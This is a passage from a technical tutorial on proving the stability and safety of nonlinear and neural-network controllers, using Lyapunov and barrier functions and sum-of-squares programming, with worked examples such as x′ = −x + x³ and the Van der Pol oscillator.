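# Certifying nonlinear controllers with sum-of-squares programming, Lipschitz and Jacobian bounds, or branch-and-bound verification

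## What has to be proved about a nonlinear controller

A control system has two parts, a plant and a controller. The plant is the system being controlled, such as a pendulum, a quadrotor or a power grid. Its state x is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment (for a pendulum, the angle and the angular velocity), and its input u is what the controller can set, such as the torque of a motor. The controller is a rule π that turns the state into an input, u = π(x). The plant and controller connected together form the closed loop. In continuous time, the plant obeys a differential equation x′ = f(x, u), where x′ is the rate of change of the state, so the closed loop is x′ = f(x, π(x)). In discrete time, the plant's next state is x⁺ = f(x, u), so the closed loop is x⁺ = f(x, π(x)).

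Designers usually want the closed loop to settle at an equilibrium, a state that it stays in once there. By convention, the equilibrium is at the origin, x = 0. If the plant and controller are both linear, a closed loop that converges to the equilibrium from nearby also converges from everywhere else. A nonlinear closed loop may not. For example, a robot that recovers from a small push may fall after a large one. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium. *Ask the Experts* (Packard, Topcu and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator, x₁′ = −x₂ and x₂′ = x₁ + (x₁² − 1)x₂. Trajectories that start inside a certain closed curve converge to the origin, and those that start outside it diverge. Finding such a boundary, or even a decent estimate of it, is difficult in general.

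Certifying a controller means proving that a particular set of starting states lies inside the region of attraction, or that no trajectory from those states becomes unsafe. Either proof reduces to proving that an inequality holds at every state in some region. Sum-of-squares programming, bounds on derivatives and branch-and-bound are three ways to do this.

### A one-state example

Take a plant with a single state, x′ = x + x³ + u. Without any input it runs away from the origin. The controller u = −2x turns it into the closed loop

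x′ = −x + x³.

The right-hand side is zero at −1, 0 and 1, so these are the equilibria. It is negative between 0 and 1 and positive between −1 and 0, so the state moves towards 0 from either side. Outside that range the cubic term is larger than the linear one, and the state grows without bound. The region of attraction of 0 is therefore the open interval from −1 to 1.

Tedrake's *Underactuated Robotics* (2024) introduces regions of attraction with this equation, and SciML's software tutorial *Estimating the Region of Attraction* trains a neural network to recover the interval. The example is useful because the right answer is obvious, so any part of the interval that a method fails to certify is a shortcoming of the method, not of the controller.

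### Lyapunov functions

For most nonlinear systems, nobody can write down a formula for the trajectories. Lyapunov's method avoids the need for one by using a single scalar function of the state. Tedrake motivates the method with a damped pendulum, using its energy as the function. Along every trajectory, friction reduces the energy at a rate of b times the square of the angular velocity, where b is the damping coefficient. One can therefore conclude, without solving the equation of motion, that the pendulum comes to rest.

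A Lyapunov function V generalises the energy. On some region around the equilibrium it must satisfy

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x,

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 for every x other than 0.

Here ∇V is the gradient, the vector of V's partial derivatives. By the chain rule, its dot product with the velocity f(x, π(x)) is V′, the rate at which V changes as the state moves. In discrete time the decrease condition becomes V(x⁺) − V(x) < 0. A stronger version uses a constant κ > 0 to set a minimum rate of decrease. In continuous time it requires V′ ≤ −κV, which gives V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0))·e^(−κt). In discrete time it requires V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), with κ < 1. A function proposed as V is called a candidate, and it becomes a certificate once the conditions are proved.

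The pendulum's energy narrowly fails the strict condition, because the loss is zero at the instant the pendulum reverses at the top of a swing. LaSalle's theorem covers such cases. If V never rises and the trajectory stays bounded, the state converges to the largest set in which it could remain forever with V′ = 0. A pendulum cannot remain at the top of a swing, so those turning points are not in the set.

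Showing that V falls throughout a region does not prove convergence from that region, because the state might leave while V is still falling, and V may rise outside. The remedy is to check the condition on a sublevel set, the set of states with V(x) ≤ ρ for some number ρ. Suppose this set is bounded and V′ < 0 everywhere in it except at the origin. A trajectory could leave only if V rose above ρ, but V is falling at every state where V = ρ. The set is therefore invariant, meaning that a trajectory that starts in it stays in it.

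Convergence follows from the same two facts. V decreases along the trajectory and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit c ≥ 0. If c were positive, the state would stay in the set where c ≤ V(x) ≤ ρ. That set is closed and bounded and excludes the origin, so V′ has a negative maximum −δ on it. V would then fall by at least δ per unit of time and eventually become negative, which is impossible. Hence c = 0, and since V vanishes only at the origin, the state converges to the origin. The whole sublevel set therefore lies inside the region of attraction, and it is the certified region.

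In discrete time, a state can jump out of the sublevel set V ≤ ρ without landing on its boundary. This cannot happen if V decreases at every state in the set, because then V(x⁺) < V(x) ≤ ρ. But if the check covers only a box around the equilibrium and the sublevel set extends beyond the box, the next state can land outside the box, where the decrease has not been checked. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, certify the part of the sublevel set inside the box and also require that one step from any state in that part ends in the box. For continuous time, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, instead require that the velocity never points outwards on the part of the box's surface inside the sublevel set.

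For the one-state example the natural candidate is V = x². Its gradient is 2x, so

V′ = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x² + 2x⁴.

The sublevel sets x² ≤ ρ are intervals centred on the origin. Each method has to prove that 2x² − 2x⁴ is positive on such an interval, except at 0, for as large a ρ as possible. A sound proof is only possible for ρ < 1, because the region of attraction ends at −1 and 1.

### Barrier functions

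Safety is a different requirement from convergence. A car may wander about its lane for ever without settling, so long as it never leaves it. A barrier function h describes the safe states as those with h(x) ≥ 0, and the condition on it is

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x) for every x with h(x) ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. Deep inside the safe set h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all. A trajectory that starts with h > 0 satisfies h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0))·e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. For starts exactly on the edge the argument also needs a gradient that does not vanish there, a proviso that *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) includes in its definition. Every Lyapunov sublevel set supplies a barrier function for free, namely h = ρ − V.

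The condition at the boundary B = 0 is easy to get wrong. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, by Prajna and Jadbabaie, uses the opposite sign, with B ≤ 0 at the starting states and B > 0 at the unsafe ones. Its main theorem requires only that B′ ≤ 0 wherever B = 0, which is too weak. For example, let x′ = 1 and B = x³. B is zero only at x = 0, where B′ = 3x² is also zero, so the condition holds, yet the state moves from −1 to 1 through the barrier. The paper's more restrictive version, which requires B′ ≤ 0 at every state, works. So does the strict condition in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020), which requires B′ < 0 wherever B = 0.

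### One form for every claim

Moved to one side, each of these conditions says that an expression F(x) is non-negative at every state of a set.

| Claim | Expression F(x) | Set |
|---|---|---|
| V is positive away from the equilibrium | V(x) − ε‖x‖², with a small ε > 0 | region of interest |
| V falls, continuous time | −∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) − κV(x) | V(x) ≤ ρ |
| V falls, discrete time | (1 − κ)V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) | V(x) ≤ ρ |
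| Trajectories stay safe | ∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) + αh(x) | h(x) ≥ 0 |

None of the expressions contains a trajectory, so a question about infinitely long motions becomes one about the sign of a function. Researchers on neural-network verification state their problems in the same form, which is why control engineers can use tools built for image classifiers.

No number of simulation runs can prove that every starting state in a region converges, because each run covers only one starting state for a finite time. In the one-state example, a trajectory that starts at 1.000001, just outside the region of attraction, is still within 0.001 of 1 after three time units, so a short simulation would not show that it fails to converge. The number of runs needed also grows quickly with the number of states, since a grid with 100 values per state takes 10,000 runs for two states and a trillion for six. Packard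 and colleagues recommend plotting simulated trajectories for systems with two or three states and look for an analytical approach to larger ones.

Evaluating F at sampled states avoids the problem of finite time, but F may still be negative between samples. Tedrake notes that smoothness assumptions could extend the result beyond the sample points, and bounds on derivatives make that idea rigorous. On its own, sampling can only disprove the claim, by finding a state with F(x) < 0.

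### Neural-network controllers

Much of the recent work concerns controllers that are neural networks. A network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to every entry:

zₖ₊₁ = σ(Wₖzₖ + bₖ), starting from z₀ = x.

A last layer, usually without σ, gives the input u. Training sets the weights. Two common choices of σ are ReLU, which is max(0, s), and tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. A ReLU network is linear on each of many pieces of the state space, with kinks where the pieces meet. A tanh network is smooth but is not a polynomial. Yang and colleagues subtract the network's output at the equilibrium, add the input that the equilibrium requires, and clip the result to the actuator's limits, so the controller holds the equilibrium by construction. They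 sometimes make V a network too, in a form that is positive away from the equilibrium for any weights, so only the decrease condition remains to be checked. That condition is still a complicated expression, which in discrete time contains V applied to f applied to π.

### Soundness and completeness

A method for checking F(x) ≥ 0 on a set can return three answers: the claim holds, the claim fails, or unknown. The method is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it eventually decides every claim. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Definitions differ on whether a sound method may report false violations. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires genuine counterexamples as well as valid proofs, whereas the definition in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural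 Networks* (2019) allows false violations.

A complete verification method can still fail to give an answer in practice. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe tries a quick incomplete check and then a complete one, but the complete check has a time limit and returns an inconclusive result if time runs out. Even when a complete method finishes, it decides only whether the inequality holds for the candidate V it was given. It may correctly reject that V for a stable closed loop when some other V would have worked. Similarly, *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) notes that failure to find a polynomial barrier function does not show that the system is unsafe.

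### Where conservatism comes from

Conservatism is the gap between what is true of the closed loop and what a method proves about it. It has three sources: the limited family of functions from which the certificate is chosen, the looseness of the bound used to check the certificate, and the limits on the region checked.

The family of functions being searched can lack a valid certificate even when the system is stable. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) discusses the system x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y. Every trajectory converges to the origin, as V = log(1 + x²) + y² proves, but the system has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree, and no ratio of polynomials works either. The trajectory from (1, k) passes through (e^(k−1)/k, 1) on its way to the origin, so for k = 10, x climbs from 1 to about 810. As k increases, a polynomial's value grows only like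 a power of k at the starting point but exponentially at the later point, so for large k it cannot decrease along the trajectory as a Lyapunov function must.

That obstruction lies far from the origin, so a designer who needs only a bounded region might ignore it. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) cites Peet's theorem that polynomial systems that converge exponentially near the equilibrium have polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded closed sets. This can fail without exponential convergence. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) presents a globally stable two-state cubic system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function, even close to the origin. The system has no linear terms, so it converges more slowly than exponentially. In ordinary engineering problems, restricting V to one family of functions usually shrinks the certified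 region rather than preventing a proof. For the Van der Pol example, Packard and colleagues compared several quadratic choices of V and found that each certified more than the others in some direction.

Looseness arises when a method replaces F with a simpler function that lies below it. If the simpler function is non-negative, so is F, but F can be non-negative even when the simpler function is not. For example, x − x is always zero on the interval from 0 to 1, but bounding its two terms separately shows only that it lies between −1 and 1. Real methods are much tighter than this but still lose something. Li and colleagues warn that their linear lower bound may be noticeably below F, and sum-of-squares methods are loose because some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares. Looseness is the most tractable of the three sources, because more computation often reduces it without changing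 V.

The region checked can be too small or too large. Yang and colleagues give a two-state example in which the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.9x and the Lyapunov function V is the squared distance from the origin. The check covers the square where both states lie between −1 and 1. V falls at every step from a nonzero state in the square, and no step leaves the square, so the whole square can be certified. The usual procedure keeps only the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside, a disc with 79% of the square's area. The true region of attraction is the entire plane, but a check confined to the square cannot show this.

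If the region is too large, the check fails. Several earlier methods required V to decrease on a whole box, including states outside any set they could certify. In the one-state example, SciML trains its network on the box from −2 to 2. V = x² increases when the state is below −1 or above 1, so V fails a check of the full box, even though the closed loop converges from every state between −1 and 1.

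## Sum-of-squares programming: proof by algebra

Squares of real numbers are never negative, so if F(x) equals a sum of squared polynomials, then F(x) ≥ 0 at every state. This proves the inequality without examining boxes of states or bounding how fast F changes between samples. Sum-of-squares (SOS) programming finds such sums by computer. It requires the closed-loop dynamics and the Lyapunov function to be polynomials, or to become polynomials after a change of variables.

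SOS programming can also find the Lyapunov function V by treating its coefficients as unknowns, and return V together with the proof. Bounds on derivatives and branch-and-bound only check a V that somebody has already supplied.

### From a polynomial to a matrix

Parrilo and Lall (2003), in *Sum of Squares*, work through the polynomial

p(x, y) = 2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴.

Two of its terms can be negative, so it is not obvious that p never is. Every term has degree four, so the polynomials to be squared can contain only x², y² and xy. Put these three monomials in a vector z = (x², y², xy). Any sum of products of its entries has the form zᵀQz, where Q is a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix called a Gram matrix:

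zᵀQz = q₁₁x⁴ + q₂₂y⁴ + 2q₁₃x³y + 2q₂₃xy³ + (q₃₃ + 2q₁₂)x²y².

For this to equal p, the coefficients must match: q₁₁ = 2, q₂₂ = 5, q₁₃ = 1, q₂₃ = 0 and q₃₃ + 2q₁₂ = −1. The last equation leaves some freedom, because x²y² is both the product of x² and y² and the square of xy. Writing q₁₂ = −λ gives a whole family of Gram matrices for the same polynomial:

```
  2    −λ     1
 −λ     5     0
  1     0   2λ−1
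```

The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some matrix Q in the family is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Such a matrix factors as Q = LᵀL, so p = zᵀLᵀLz = ‖Lz‖², which is the sum of the squared entries of Lz. Conversely, if p is a sum of squares, the coefficients of the polynomials being squared form the rows of a matrix L, and LᵀL is a positive semidefinite Gram matrix for p.

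Here λ = 0 fails, since it puts −1 on the diagonal. λ = 1 works, and factoring the matrix gives

p = (x² + xy)² + (x² − y²)² + (2y²)²,

which anyone can confirm by multiplying out. Parrilo and Lall's numerical solution has λ = 3, for which two squares are enough: p = ½(2x² − 3y² + xy)² + ½(y² + 3xy)². Any λ between about 0.77 and 3 gives a valid proof.

Finding λ is a small semidefinite program, which is a search for a matrix that satisfies given linear equations and has no negative eigenvalues. These problems are convex. The average of two positive semidefinite Gram matrices for p is another one, so the valid choices don't split into separate regions where a solver could get stuck. The procedure is the same for larger polynomials, but the vector z is longer, there are more free parameters, and the matrix grows quickly with the number of states.

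### Finding V and its proof together

The coefficients of p may themselves be unknown, as long as they enter linearly. If V is a polynomial with unknown coefficients and the closed loop is known, then V′ = ∇V · f is also linear in those coefficients. Requiring both V and −V′ to be sums of squares therefore gives a single semidefinite program, whose unknowns are the coefficients of V and the entries of two Gram matrices. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* points out that general theorems that stable systems have Lyapunov functions seldom help anyone find one, so an automatic search is useful.

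Parrilo and Lall apply this to a system they credit to Miroslav Krstić:

x′ = −x + (1 + x)y, y′ = −(1 + x)x.

Searching over polynomials of degree four, they find

V = 6x² − 2xy + 8y² − 2y³ + 3x⁴ + 6x²y² + 3y⁴.

Differentiating V along the trajectories gives

−V′ = 10x² + 2xy + 2y² − 2x³ + 4x²y − 4xy² + 12x⁴ + 6x²y²,

and with z = (x, y, x², xy), one Gram matrix for −V′ is

```
 10    1   −1    2
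  1    2    0   −2
 −1    0   12    0
  2   −2    0    6
```

A symmetric matrix is positive definite if the determinants of its top-left blocks are all positive. Here they are 10, 19, 226 and 688, so −V′ is positive everywhere except at the origin. V passes the same test and grows without bound in every direction, so every trajectory in the plane converges to the origin.

In this example, nobody had to guess V, and a sceptic can check the result by hand without knowing how the solver works. Most solvers return decimals rather than whole numbers, so rounding errors need attention, but finding the certificate and checking it remain separate tasks. Cunis (2025), in *Nonlinear Sum-of-squares Optimization*, applies this division of labour to aircraft certification, where the manufacturer does the hard work of generating the certificate and the regulator only has to verify it, which is much easier.

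### Multipliers: proving an inequality on part of the state space

Krstić's system is unusual because it is globally stable. In the one-state example x′ = −x + x³, the expression to be proved non-negative is 2x² − 2x⁴, which is negative when |x| > 1, so it cannot be a sum of squares. The proof has to use the restriction to states with x² ≤ ρ.

Suppose F must be non-negative wherever another polynomial g is non-negative. It is enough to find a sum of squares s, called a multiplier, for which

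F − s·g is also a sum of squares.

At a state with g ≥ 0, the product s·g is non-negative, so F ≥ s·g ≥ 0. Where g is negative, s·g can be negative, so F can be negative there too. Control engineers call this the generalised S-procedure. A set defined by several inequalities uses one multiplier for each. The multiplier for an equation b(x) = 0 can have either sign, because the product is zero wherever the equation holds.

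To prove that V falls on the sublevel set V ≤ ρ, take g = ρ − V. The condition becomes

−V′ − ε‖x‖² − s(ρ − V) is a sum of squares,

where the small constant ε > 0 makes the decrease strict away from the origin. Packard and colleagues use a value of one millionth in their column for IEEE Control Systems Magazine's *Ask the Expert* (2010).

Putinar's theorem, from 1993, explains why multipliers work so often. Suppose the inequalities g₁ ≥ 0, …, gₘ ≥ 0 that describe the set include a bound on the size of the state, such as R² − ‖x‖² ≥ 0. Then every polynomial that is strictly positive on the set can take the form

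F = s₀ + s₁g₁ + … + sₘgₘ,

with every s a sum of squares. The theorem does not say in advance how high the degrees must be. In practice one fixes a degree, runs the solver and tries a higher degree if it fails. There is also a mismatch with stability problems, since the theorem asks for strict positivity and −V′ is zero at the equilibrium. A proof may still exist there, as the one-state example shows, but Putinar's theorem does not promise it.

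### The one-state example

With V = x² and the multiplier s = 2x², the terms of degree four cancel:

2x² − 2x⁴ − 2x²(ρ − x²) = 2(1 − ρ)x².

For any ρ below 1, the right-hand side is a positive constant times a square. This certifies every interval x² ≤ ρ with ρ < 1, and together these intervals make up the whole region of attraction, from −1 to 1. At ρ = 1 the right-hand side is zero, so the proof no longer shows strict decrease, which fails at −1 and 1 because both points are equilibria.

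The identity also gives a rate of convergence, because it implies that V′ ≤ −2(1 − ρ)V on the interval x² ≤ ρ. For starting states between −0.9 and 0.9, ρ is 0.81, so V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−0.38t).

The algebraic proof is exact, so it needs no special treatment of the equilibrium. Both sides of the identity are zero at x = 0, and the right-hand side is positive at every other state. A method that replaces 2x² − 2x⁴ with a slightly lower bound would fail at x = 0, however good the bound, because the expression is exactly zero there.

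A solver can find this multiplier without a hint. A quadratic sum of squares with a constant term would make the expression negative at the origin, so s must be ax² for some a ≥ 0. Then

2x² − 2x⁴ − ax²(ρ − x²) = (2 − aρ)x² + (a − 2)x⁴.

This is a sum of squares exactly when a ≥ 2 and aρ ≤ 2. Both conditions can hold only if ρ ≤ 1, and at ρ = 1, a must equal 2.

### Enlarging the certified region

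The condition aρ ≤ 2 contains a product of two unknowns. It is linear in either one when the other is fixed, but not in both together. Such problems are called bilinear and are generally not convex.

When V is fixed, the only product of unknowns is ρ times the multiplier s, which bisection on ρ can handle. Each step fixes ρ and solves a semidefinite program for s, then raises ρ if the program succeeds or lowers it if the program fails. Packard and colleagues do this for the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator. They linearise the system at the origin as x′ = Ax and solve AᵀP + PA = −I for P, which gives V = 1.5x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂². Bisection with a quadratic multiplier then certifies the region V ≤ 2.3, an ellipse with an area of about 6.5.

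For a fixed V there is also a way to avoid the product. Suppose V′ is negative near the origin. As the sublevel set grows, the decrease condition first fails at a state where V′ = 0, so one can ask for the lowest value of V among such states other than the origin. In the one-state example it suffices that

x²(x² − ρ) + cV′ = (1 + 2c)x⁴ − (ρ + 2c)x²

is a sum of squares for some constant c of either sign. This is linear in ρ and c together, so one semidefinite program finds the largest ρ, which is 1, at c = −½. Shen (2020), in *Convex Optimization and Machine Learning for Scalable Verification and Control*, blames inequality constraints and their multipliers for much of the bulk of SOS programs. Her reformulation has no multipliers, and it checks the polynomial identity at a finite number of sampled points while still guaranteeing that the result is correct.

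A better V can enlarge the region much further than a better multiplier, but then the product sV appears, with unknown coefficients in both factors. There must also be a measure of size to maximise. Packard and colleagues choose a simple function h, such as the squared distance from the origin, and look for the largest β for which the set h ≤ β fits inside the certified region. They alternate between two steps:

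1. Keep V fixed and solve for the multipliers.
2. Keep the multipliers fixed and solve for V.

Each step is convex or needs only a bisection, and the previous step's solution remains available, so the result never gets worse. On the Van der Pol example, 30 rounds with a degree-six V certify almost the whole region of attraction. The largest disc inside the new set has radius 1.52 and area 7.3, which makes it larger in area than the ellipse that the first V certified.

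Alternation can also stop too early. In the one-state example, if we alternate between a and ρ starting from a = 4, the largest ρ allowed is ½. With ρ fixed at ½, any a between 2 and 4 is acceptable, and the solver may return any of them because the only aim is to maximise ρ. If it returns 4 again, the search ends with ρ = ½, although the true maximum is 1. Cunis and Legat (2022), in *Sequential sum-of-squares programming for analysis of nonlinear systems*, note that alternating methods have no general guarantee of convergence.

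Cunis and Legat's sequential SOS programming changes V and the multipliers s at the same time. Near the current guess (s₀, V₀), the product sV is approximately s₀V + sV₀ − s₀V₀, which is linear in the unknowns s and V. The method solves the resulting convex problem, uses a line search to decide how far to move towards the solution, and repeats from the new guess. Cunis and Legat compare it with an earlier alternating method on polynomial models of an aircraft's motion, using β to measure the size of the certified region.

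| Aircraft model | Degree of V | Alternation: size certified, time | Sequential SOS: size certified, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 2 | 1.514, 10.9 s | 1.515, 2.8 s |
| Two states | 4 | 1.760, 48.1 s | 1.772, 3.7 s |
| Four states | 2 | 0.353, 113.2 s | 0.354, 9.3 s |
| Four states | 4 | 2.749, 465.5 s | 2.788, 25.2 s |

The gain is mostly in time, by a factor of 4 to 18. In the last sequential run, the solver had numerical trouble and stopped early, and its solution satisfies the constraint only to within about 0.000015.

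Convergence is guaranteed only if the first guess is close enough to a solution and the linearised problem has a unique solution that changes only slightly when the data change slightly. The linearisation ignores the product (s − s₀)(V − V₀), so an intermediate guess may not satisfy the true condition. The safest final step is to fix V and solve the ordinary convex problem for its multipliers. Cunis's later work also solves for the controller. For a four-state aircraft model, he reports that the method found a Lyapunov function and a feedback law together in nine iterations.

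### From Parrilo's thesis to LQR-trees

Hilbert asked in the nineteenth century which non-negative polynomials are sums of squares, and Shor used sums of squares to minimise polynomials in 1987. The method reached control theory through Parrilo's doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *Structured Semidefinite Programs and Semialgebraic Geometry Methods in Robustness and Optimization* (2000). By then, efficient solvers for semidefinite programs existed. Parrilo's later journal article, *Semidefinite programming relaxations for semialgebraic problems*, sets out a hierarchy of such programs for any finite system of polynomial equations and inequalities, in which each level is limited to proofs of a certain degree.

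Papachristodoulou and Prajna (2002), from the same institute, soon extended the method to more systems. *On the Construction of Lyapunov Functions using the Sum of Squares Decomposition* adds multipliers for equations, inequalities and integral constraints, which let them treat uncertain parameters and some non-polynomial systems. In one example with six states, they found no quadratic V but did find one of degree four. They ran these searches with SOSTOOLS, which Prajna, Papachristodoulou and colleagues describe as a free MATLAB toolbox that translates sums of squares into semidefinite programs. Their later survey, *A Tutorial on Sum of Squares Techniques for Systems Analysis*, also covers systems that switch between modes and systems with time delays.

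Robotics researchers then used SOS proofs inside a motion planner. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard controller for a linearised plant, and its design produces a quadratic function that can serve as V. The proof for a single regulator usually covers only a small region around its goal. In *LQR-trees* (2010), Tedrake and colleagues covered a larger region with many regulators. Their algorithm picks a random state and computes a trajectory from it to the goal or to a trajectory already in the tree. It then designs a time-varying regulator that holds the plant near the new trajectory.

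SOS programming certifies a "funnel" around each trajectory, the set of states with V(x, t) ≤ ρ(t). No closed-loop trajectory can leave the funnel through its side if V′ ≤ ρ′ wherever V = ρ(t). Because this condition applies only where an equation holds, its multiplier can have either sign. Each funnel ends inside the next one or inside the region certified around the goal. The planner skips any sample that already lies in a funnel and stops when new samples rarely fall outside, so the separately certified funnels together provide a controller for a large region.

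### Non-negative polynomials that are not sums of squares

The standard example of a non-negative polynomial that is not a sum of squares is the Motzkin polynomial,

M(x, y) = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y².

M is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x²y². But it is not a sum of squares. Suppose it were, with M = g₁² + g₂² + …. Each g would have degree at most three. When y = 0, M equals 1, so each g must be constant along the x-axis, and likewise along the y-axis. Each g can therefore contain only a constant and terms in xy, x²y and xy². When such a polynomial is squared, x²y² arises only from the square of the xy term, so its coefficient in the sum cannot be negative, but its coefficient in M is −3.

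Hilbert showed in 1888 that non-negativity and being a sum of squares coincide in only three cases: polynomials in one variable, quadratic polynomials, and polynomials of degree four in two variables. The sum-of-squares condition therefore excludes no non-negative polynomials in the one-state example. The Motzkin polynomial, with two variables and degree six, lies just outside these cases. Requiring a sum of squares instead of non-negativity introduces this gap but makes the problem tractable. Deciding whether a general polynomial of degree four or more is non-negative is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

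Extra computation can often prove that a polynomial is non-negative even when it is not a sum of squares. Parrilo and Lall multiply M by x² + y² + 1, which is always positive, and find that the product is a sum of five squares, which proves M ≥ 0. Artin's theorem guarantees that a similar proof always exists, because every non-negative polynomial is a sum of squares of ratios of polynomials. On a bounded region, Putinar's theorem guarantees an algebraic proof that M + ε is positive for any ε > 0. Engineers are therefore more likely to meet a true inequality whose proof has too high a degree for their computer than one with no algebraic proof.

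### Stable systems without a polynomial Lyapunov function

A more serious limit is that some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function. One is the example given earlier, x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y, which Ahmadi, Krstić and Parrilo published in 2011. A global SOS proof will fail for this system no matter how high the degree.

A bounded region is a different matter. Take V = x² + ρy² for any ρ > 0, with the multiplier s = x²/ρ. Multiplying out gives

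−V′ − s(ρ − V) = (x − xy)² + 2ρy² + x⁴/ρ,

which is a sum of squares and is zero only at the origin. It certifies the ellipse V ≤ ρ, which reaches from −1 to 1 in y and from −√ρ to √ρ in x. With ρ equal to a million, the ellipse extends to x = 1,000. A quadratic V and a quadratic multiplier are thus enough for a region as wide as one likes, although each width needs its own V, and larger values of y need another choice.

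Jones and Peet, in *Converse Lyapunov Functions and Converging Inner Approximations to Maximal Regions of Attraction*, aim for a general result of this kind. They consider polynomial systems that converge exponentially near the equilibrium and whose region of attraction fits inside a ball. Their starting point is the function

W(x) = 1 − exp(−λ ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖^(2β) dt),

where x(t) is the trajectory that starts at x, β is a whole number and λ > 0. Outside the region of attraction they set W = 1. The set W < 1 is then exactly the region of attraction. Nobody can write W down without solving the differential equation, so Jones and Peet look for a polynomial J that lies above it. They require J(0) ≥ 0, J ≥ 1 on the surface of the ball and, inside the ball,

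∇J · f ≤ λ‖x‖^(2β)(J − 1).

These conditions imply J ≥ W, so every state in the ball with J < 1 belongs to the region of attraction. With λ and β fixed in advance, all the conditions are linear in J, so a single convex program finds the best J of a given degree by minimising its integral, without alternation or an initial guess. The same inequality appears in Cunis's lecture as a relaxed form of Zubov's equation, V′ = φ(x)(V − 1), where φ is positive away from the origin. In the one-state example, V = x² satisfies Zubov's equation exactly when φ is the multiplier found earlier, 2x².

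Jones and Peet's main theorem is that, for large enough λ and β, the volume of the region of attraction left uncertified shrinks to zero as the degree of J increases. The printed proof has a gap at the equilibrium. It applies Putinar's theorem to an inequality that is supposed to be strict throughout the ball, but both sides are zero at the origin. The sets certified at each degree are unaffected because their validity does not depend on Putinar's theorem, but the convergence claim needs a repaired proof. Even with one, the theorem would not give the degree a particular system requires, and an individual program may return an empty set.

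### Sines, cosines and other non-polynomial terms

The equations of a pendulum or a robot arm contain sines and cosines of angles, which are not polynomials. Replacing them with the first few terms of a Taylor series gives a polynomial system, but a proof about that system applies to the real one only if it also accounts for the error. An exact alternative is to treat s = sin θ and c = cos θ as new states. If ω is the angular velocity, they obey

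s′ = cω, c′ = −sω, with s² + c² = 1.

Everything is now polynomial, and a multiplier of either sign brings in the equation s² + c² = 1.

Papachristodoulou and Prajna test this on a frictionless pendulum that hangs from a rotating arm. With the gravitational constant set to 10 and the other parameters to 1, its equation is ω′ = sc − 10s. They give the solver no information about energy and ask for a V that combines ω², s², c², c and a constant. The answer is

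V = 0.33445ω² + 1.4615s² + 1.7959c² − 6.689c + 4.8931.

Because s² + c² = 1, this equals 0.6689 times ½ω² + ½c² − 10c, plus a constant. The motion conserves ½ω² + ½c² − 10c, so the function the solver found is a scaled and shifted version of the pendulum's energy as seen from the rotating arm. Since V stays constant along every trajectory, the proof shows that a pendulum starting near the bottom remains near it. It does not show that the pendulum converges to the bottom, which does not happen without friction.

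With the arm's speed left as an unknown parameter, the solver finds a V that has its minimum at the hanging position as long as the squared speed is below 9.998. The true threshold is 10, above which the hanging position is unstable.

A controller can use the new variables too. For example, Shen's thesis includes a pendulum with the feedback law u = 6.87s + 0.36(c + 1) − 4.65ω (coefficients rounded). The law is linear in s, c and ω, so the closed loop remains polynomial.

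The change of variables is exact because the equation s² + c² = 1 describes exactly the possible pairs of sine and cosine. Square roots work similarly, since r = √x is the same as r² = x with r ≥ 0. An exponential is harder because no polynomial equation links the new state w = eˣ to x, even though its derivative, w′ = wx′, is polynomial. The proof must then cover pairs of x and w that can never occur, though extra inequalities can exclude most of them. The tanh function, common in neural-network controllers, has the same problem.

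## Sum-of-squares proofs for neural-network controllers

Most neural networks are not polynomials, so they cannot enter a sum-of-squares proof directly. The usual remedy is to give each neuron's output its own variable y and to write down polynomial equations and inequalities that tie y to the neuron's input. The controller's output u is linear in the last layer's variables, so for a polynomial plant V′ becomes a polynomial in the state and the neuron outputs together. The proof then needs multipliers sᵢ and tⱼ for which

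−V′ − Σ sᵢgᵢ − Σ tⱼhⱼ is a sum of squares,

where the constraints gᵢ ≥ 0 and hⱼ = 0 describe the neurons and the region.

The constraints may allow neuron outputs that the network never produces. V then has to decrease for those outputs too, so loose constraints can make a true claim unprovable.

### Encoding ReLU exactly

For a ReLU neuron with input v, three conditions pin down the output completely:

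y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y(y − v) = 0.

The equation leaves only two possibilities, y = 0 and y = v, and the inequalities select the larger one.

The one-state plant x′ = x + x³ + u shows how this enters a proof. Its controller u = −2x is also a small ReLU network, u = −2y₁ + 2y₂, with y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(−x). With V = x² and the same multiplier as before, 2x², one can check by multiplying out that

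−V′ − 2x²(ρ − x²) = 2(1 − ρ)x² + 4(y₁ − y₂ − x)² + 8(y₁ − x)(y₂ + x) − 4y₁(y₁ − x) − 4y₂(y₂ + x).

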